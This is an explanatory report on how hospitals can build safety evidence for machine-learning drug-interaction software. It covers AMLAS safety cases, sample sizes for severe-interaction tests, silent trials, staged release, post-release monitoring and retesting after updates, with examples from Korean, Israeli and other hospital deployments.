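None of these rules sets a minimum sensitivity for severe interactions, explicitly requires testing on new drugs, or defines how many patients with a disease are enough. Regulators can't easily set a single threshold, because the acceptable miss rate depends on the drugs and on who else is checking for interactions. But they could require developers to report these results without setting a pass mark.

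Software that follows the FDA's existing advice could give the hospital pharmacist some of the missing information. The agency recommends that software show missing or unexpected inputs. A drug absent from the training data is arguably an unexpected input, so a developer following that advice would display "not assessed" instead of a blank screen. The drug company's analysts get no such message, and a drug pair that the model can't assess may sit at the bottom of their list.

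## What evidence should be in place before and after first use?

No regulator sets a pass mark, so a hospital or drug company that adopts an interaction model must decide how much evidence is enough. Operators of nuclear plants and railways face the same problem and often handle it with an assurance case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call it a safety case, as the NHS standards do, and use a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

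Suppose a developer claims that its software misses fewer than 1 in 100 severe interactions among one hospital's adult inpatients, based on a test in which the software caught all 299 severe interactions. The developer must then show that the test cases were absent from the training data, that clinicians graded their severity, and that the cases resemble what this hospital prescribes. If the cases came from the training data, the results do not support the claim.

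The claim also holds only under stated conditions, such as the version of the model, the drugs it covers and the way pharmacists use it. If the hospital extends the software to children, it needs a new safety case, even if nobody has seen the software make a mistake.

The claim that a system is "acceptably safe" is too vague to test. The template in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) replaces it with a claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and adds a side claim that meeting them makes the system safe enough. The side claim deserves the most scrutiny, because software can meet every requirement on a list that omits the worst hazard. The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so the hospital should ask someone independent to look for flaws in it.

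### AMLAS and three checklists

Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, published AMLAS as a method for building such a case while a team develops a machine-learning model. It has six stages, applied here to an interaction model:

| AMLAS stage | Work for an interaction model |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Describe the wards, users and other software, and decide how much of the protection depends on the model |
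| Safety requirements | Turn "don't miss dangerous combinations" into a number, such as a sensitivity for severe interactions |
| Data | Show where the labels came from and which drugs are missing |
| Model learning | Record how the team built and chose the model |
| Verification | Test it on cases and drugs kept out of development |
| Deployment | Connect it to the prescribing system and test the two together |

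The team can repeat the cycle, since a failed test may require it to revisit the data or correct a requirement.

Scoping matters a lot for interaction models because they rarely work alone. AMLAS allows a lighter requirement for the model if an ordinary component, such as a rule-based checker, backs it up. It also calls for teams to consider what human users contribute, including their automation bias, so a hospital can't assume that pharmacists will catch whatever the model misses.

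AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk, but Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from the performance of an existing system, published standards, or the views of experts and users. For interaction software, the obvious starting point is the hospital's existing checker.

Three checklists help with reporting and judging the evidence, though a study can follow all three and still describe a poor model. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report, including its data, outcome definition and performance. PROBAST+AI (2025) gives reviewers questions for judging whether a study's participants, inputs, outcomes or analysis could have biased the results, and whether the study fits their intended use. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early live use, when, as *Beyond Time Saved* notes, the product keeps changing and staff work alongside it. Studies that follow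 it should describe the users, the errors and each modification.

### A worked case for hospital pharmacists

Suppose a hospital wants a pair-level model to help pharmacists decide which patients to review first. Every hour, the software reads each adult inpatient's medicines and flags combinations that could cause severe harm. Pharmacists see flagged patients first and everyone else within 24 hours. The existing checker keeps running, and the model cannot hide the checker's alerts.

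The hospital excludes children, pregnant patients, emergency orders, biological drugs, lithium and any drug absent from the model's training data. For these, the software displays "not assessed". Staff may not use the absence of a flag as a reason to cancel a review or call a combination safe.

The hospital then lists what could go wrong. The thresholds here are examples, and clinicians would need to agree on their own thresholds before testing starts.

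| Hazard | Evidence | Acceptance threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses a severe interaction, so the patient waits for a review | Severe interactions from incident files, chart reviews and recent label changes, graded by a panel | The checker and model together miss under 1%, with 95% confidence | Review of every patient within 24 hours, and a manual check of new drugs |
| A false flag leads someone to stop a needed drug | Simulated cases that pharmacists work through with and without false flags | Wrong stops rise by less than 5 percentage points | Flags never block an order, and the prescriber must agree before anyone stops a drug on a protected list, such as anti-rejection medicines |
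| Staff use the model outside the tested cohorts | Separate results for each disease cohort, and test runs with excluded patients | Sensitivity for severe interactions above 90% in each cohort, with 95% confidence, and "not assessed" for every excluded patient | Pharmacist review in the usual order |
| The software reads a stale drug list | Timed test orders, and a comparison with lists that pharmacists confirmed at the bedside | 99% of changes reach the model within an hour | Time of the last update on screen, and a return to the usual order of review if the feed stops |

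The threshold for false flags is hard to meet, given how often the students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed wrong alerts. If pharmacists wrongly stop a safe drug 7% of the time without the model, as those students did, a study needs about 340 simulated cases in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points when the model makes no difference. It would need more if each pharmacist handled many cases, since one person's answers tend to be similar.

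An up-to-date drug list can also be wrong. If a patient takes ibuprofen from home and nobody records it, the hourly update won't catch it, so the hospital also compares lists at the bedside. Patient-level models have the same problem with blood results. Only 15 of the 56 models in *Towards a prescribing monitoring system for medication safety evaluation* used information about how a patient's results or treatment had changed over time.

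### Why the test needs about 300 severe interactions

If the software misses a share *p* of severe interactions, its chance of catching all *n* in a fair sample is:

chance of no misses = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the software missed 1% of cases, the chance of no misses in 299 cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The chance would be even smaller at a higher miss rate. This is what "95% confidence" that the miss rate is below 1% means here.

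A team can allow a few misses if it tests more cases:

| Misses allowed | Cases to show under 1% missed | Cases to show under 5% missed | Cases to show under 10% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 61 |

The last column gives the minimum for each disease cohort in the worked case, which is 29 severe interactions with no miss.

The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it tests 299 cases, finds a miss and then adds 174 more, the software has had two chances to pass, and the confidence is no longer 95%. It is often better to allow one miss from the start. Software that misses only 1 in 1,000 severe interactions would fail the zero-miss test 26% of the time, but would fail the 473-case test, which allows one miss, only 8% of the time.

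Published models are unlikely to pass the 1% test alone. With DeepDDI's recall of 0.964 on familiar drugs, the chance of catching 299 interactions in a row is less than 1 in 50,000. That recall covers all interactions, and severe ones might be easier or harder to catch. The limit is realistic only if the ordinary checker catches many of the interactions the model misses. The test cases shouldn't come from the checker's own database, because it would catch all of them by definition.

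The test cases also need to be varied. If 200 of the 299 involve warfarin, the test mostly measures how the software handles warfarin. New drugs need their own test or a "not assessed" message.

The 1% covers what the software misses, which is less than what reaches patients, because users also overlook some correct alerts.

### Four stages of release

A staged release exposes few patients to the problems that earlier tests can't reveal.

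| Stage | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The model runs on past cases kept out of development | More severe misses than the plan allows, or a cohort below its threshold |
| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output | Scores well below the retrospective test, late drug data, or more flags than pharmacists can review |
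| Limited use | Pharmacists on two wards see the flags, and a safety lead reads every override | A needed drug stopped because of a false flag, serious harm after a missed interaction, or pharmacists ignoring most flags |
| Wider use | Other wards join one at a time | A monitoring limit exceeded, or a ward whose patients differ from those tested |

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as a prospective test of a model in its intended setting that does not affect care. *The silent trial* describes one that revealed a model's failure before doctors received it. The model predicts a kidney blockage in infants, and its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored 0.85 to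 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

Other hospitals have had similar but less dramatic experiences. *DEPLOYR* describes how Stanford ran 12 models silently in its record system and found that their live performance varied. *From compute to care* describes an academic hospital's early-warning system for patients on general wards, where silent testing and a phased launch led to many updates before the full launch. The hospital's team also prepared protocols for downtime, which an interaction tool needs too.

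A silent trial can check the data feed, the number of flags and the model's accuracy, but it can't show how pharmacists will respond. It also creates an ethical problem if the hidden output identifies a patient in immediate danger. The hospital should decide beforehand who sees the most severe flags and when that person must contact the ward. Patients whose ward is contacted still count in the accuracy results, but their outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the model.

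A review led by Adelaide University researchers found no clear guidelines for these trials and wide variation in their methods and measures (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). In England, hospitals can use the results directly in documents they already need to produce. For example, a team testing AI for chest X-rays hid the AI's output from radiologists and used the findings to prepare a DCB0160 safety case (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

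### Staged tests of real medication software

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful recent example for interactions, a Korean tool that flags anticoagulant orders to hospital pharmacists. It combines 1,129 drug-interaction rules and 44 rules about the patient with a model that predicts whether an order will need a pharmacist's intervention. The team trained the model on 75,200 orders from 2020, of which 812 had needed intervention.

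Pilot testing on a few days in late 2023 produced 667 alerts, and 84 of them were technically wrong. Some used outdated laboratory results, and others miscalculated how long the patient had been on treatment. The team revised nine rules and added six. They also put the pilot orders into the training data but kept those orders out of the later tests.

The team then finalised the system and tested it at the same hospital and at two others. At least two pharmacists reviewed every order, including those without an alert, so the team could count misses:

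| Test | Orders | Orders needing intervention | Missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, two days | 466 | 12 | 0 | 73.5% |
| Hospital B, five days | 966 | 82 | 0 | 95.6% |
| Hospital C, five days | 417 | 22 | 0 | 84.6% |
| Hospital C, one day, prospective | 31 | 4 | 0 | 39.8% |

The software's sensitivity was 100% in all four tests, but the last day had only four cases, so on that day's data alone the true figure could be below 40%. Even with all 120 cases pooled, the software could miss about 2.5%. Jeong and colleagues note the short test periods and wide intervals. The reviewers may also have been more likely to judge that an order needed intervention if they could see that the system had flagged it, so a hospital repeating the test should hide the alerts from its reviewers.

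The system flagged 19% of orders at hospital A and 32% at hospital B. Pharmacists found 86% of alerts useful at hospital A but only 26.5% at hospital B. The machine-learning part produced a larger share of the alerts at hospital B, probably because more laboratory results were missing there. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of this kind of local evidence as a major gap in how medical AI reaches patients.

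The Korean test was a staged release, but only its last day was prospective, and it did not measure bleeding or other outcomes. Amazon Pharmacy similarly allowed a live test of MEDIC, a language-model system that drafts the directions on a prescription, only after the system had met safety criteria on past data (*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*).

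Sheba Medical Center in Israel has longer live experience with MedAware, software that flags orders unusual for the patient. According to *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (2026), a 2019 study of its live use found that it raised alerts on only 0.4% of orders. Clinicians judged 85% of the alerts valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to a changed order.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* also reports that Sheba's older rule-based software produced nearly 100 times as many alerts as MedAware's, while MedAware's caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If the eightfold figure is per alert, which seems likely, MedAware led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total. That may be an excellent trade-off if most of the changes prompted by the older software were trivial. Neither set of figures shows how many dangerous orders MedAware missed,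 and a test based only on alerts can't show this.

### Monitoring after release

Research on monitoring is sparse. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of how clinical AI of any kind performs after development and found 18. Only some of these covered live use, and those came mainly from radiology. They also found that monitoring was more likely to lead to action when it was linked to a process for fixing problems. Each measure therefore needs a limit, a named person who watches it, and an agreed response.

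**New drugs.** The share of orders for drugs outside the training data will grow every year unless the developer updates the model. Even a small share can affect many patients. If 2% of orders are for such drugs, a patient on ten medicines has roughly an 18% chance of taking at least one. The hospital should therefore count affected patients as well as orders, and pause prioritising reviews if too many patients have a "not assessed" message.

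Changes in prescribing can alter a model's precision even if the model stays the same. In the Korean tests, 14% of alerts led to intervention when 2.6% of orders needed one, compared with 57% when 12.9% of orders did, although the 57% is based on only seven alerts. A new guideline, a drug shortage or a new specialist clinic could shift the mix of orders in the same way. Tracking flags per 1,000 orders catches such shifts early, without waiting for patients to be harmed.

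A hospital's records can miss harm from drug interactions. A patient who bleeds after going home may go to another hospital, or to none. Staff also look harder for harm in flagged patients, which makes the model seem better than it is. Suppose 100 severe interactions occur and the model flags 80. If pharmacists find all 80 but only five of the other 20, the recorded sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%, when the true figure is 80%.

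Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients corrects this, but it finds few misses for the effort. A faster method is for the hospital to look each month for patients who had a dangerously high potassium level or a major bleed, or who were given an antidote, then check whether an interaction contributed and whether the software had flagged it. This finds only interactions that caused recognisable harm, so the hospital still needs some random review.

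Useful alerts change the outcomes they predict, which makes a model hard to evaluate after first use. Suppose the model correctly assigns a 20% risk of harm to each of 100 drug combinations. Pharmacists act on the flags and prevent 15 of the 20 expected injuries. The records now show harm in 5% of these combinations, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. If the developer recalibrates it on those records, the combinations will score 5% and may fall below the threshold for a flag. If they do, pharmacists will stop intervening and the injuries will return.

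*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac, 2026) distinguishes prognostic models, which estimate risk under the care patients actually receive, from comparative causal models, which estimate how the same patient would fare under different treatments. After a prognostic model is released, the care patients receive includes the response to the model's own flags. Scridon and colleagues found no validated causal model for choosing drugs for irregular heart rhythms, so hospitals can't expect to solve the problem by buying a better model.

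The hospital can record what the pharmacist did after each flag, keep the data from the silent trial as a reference for calibration, and have a panel judge whether each flagged combination warranted action, regardless of the patient's outcome. If wards start using the tool in random order, those still waiting provide a comparison group. Withholding severe flags for randomly chosen patients would give cleaner evidence, but few ethics committees would allow it once staff believed the tool worked.

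### When an update needs a new test

Updates range from a corrected drug name to a completely new model, and the amount of retesting should depend on what the change could break:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Corrected name or code for a few drugs | An automated check of every pair involving them |
| New record system or drug coding | Timed test orders, a comparison of drug lists and a short silent run |
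| New threshold or recalibration | Misses, false flags and calibration on recent cases |
| Retraining on new drugs or data | The severe-interaction test and each cohort, then a silent run beside the old version |
| New users or patients, or a new effect for a missing flag, such as cancelling a review | The whole assurance case |

A retrained model can have the same sensitivity as the old one and miss different interactions. If each version misses 3 of 628 severe cases, the three that the new version misses may be ones that pharmacists relied on the old version to catch. Testing both versions on the same cases shows these differences, and the release note should list the interactions that the new version no longer flags.

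The team should also update its test cases over time. If it retrains every quarter and keeps whichever version passes the same 299 cases, it is in effect fitting the model to them. It should add newly discovered severe interactions to the test and move older ones to the training data. It should also keep the previous model version ready to restore, since finding a fault may take longer than the hospital can safely wait.

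### Does strict assurance delay a useful tool?

Gathering this evidence takes considerable work. The AMLAS process produces 34 separate pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking system. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital took six months and 1,052 admissions. At Korean hospital A's rate of 12 errors in 466 orders, collecting 299 errors would take about 11,600 orders, or about 50 days of the hospital's anticoagulant prescribing, and two pharmacists would have to review each order. Severe interactions are rarer than errors overall, so collecting as many of them would take longer.

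Medication errors in England cause an estimated 712 deaths a year and contribute to another 1,708 (Bone, 2026, *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?*). If a tool prevented a tenth of the 712 nationwide, delaying it by six months would lead to about 36 more deaths.

That estimate depends on a benefit that nobody has shown. Interactions cause only some of those deaths, and reviewers still regard the effect of ordinary interaction alerts on patients as unproven. The delay is also useful because a silent trial can reveal poor performance before doctors use a model. Without one, the infant kidney model would have reached doctors sooner, but with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

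To reduce costs, the developer can run the large retrospective test once for all its customers, leaving each hospital to check its own data feed, patients and workload. *AI as an intervention* describes randomised trials as expensive. A silent trial is much cheaper and can screen out models that aren't worth testing in a randomised trial.

A hospital can shorten the wait further by starting with a weaker claim. If the model only adds flags and pharmacists keep reviewing patients in the usual order, a missed interaction mostly leaves the patient as well protected as before. Showing that the miss rate is below 5%, which takes 59 severe cases with no miss, could then be enough for limited use. The hospital would collect the rest of the 299 cases while pharmacists benefited from the flags, and only then let a missing flag move a patient down the review list. A vendor who wants the model to reduce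 pharmacists' checks from the first day should complete the full test before selling it.
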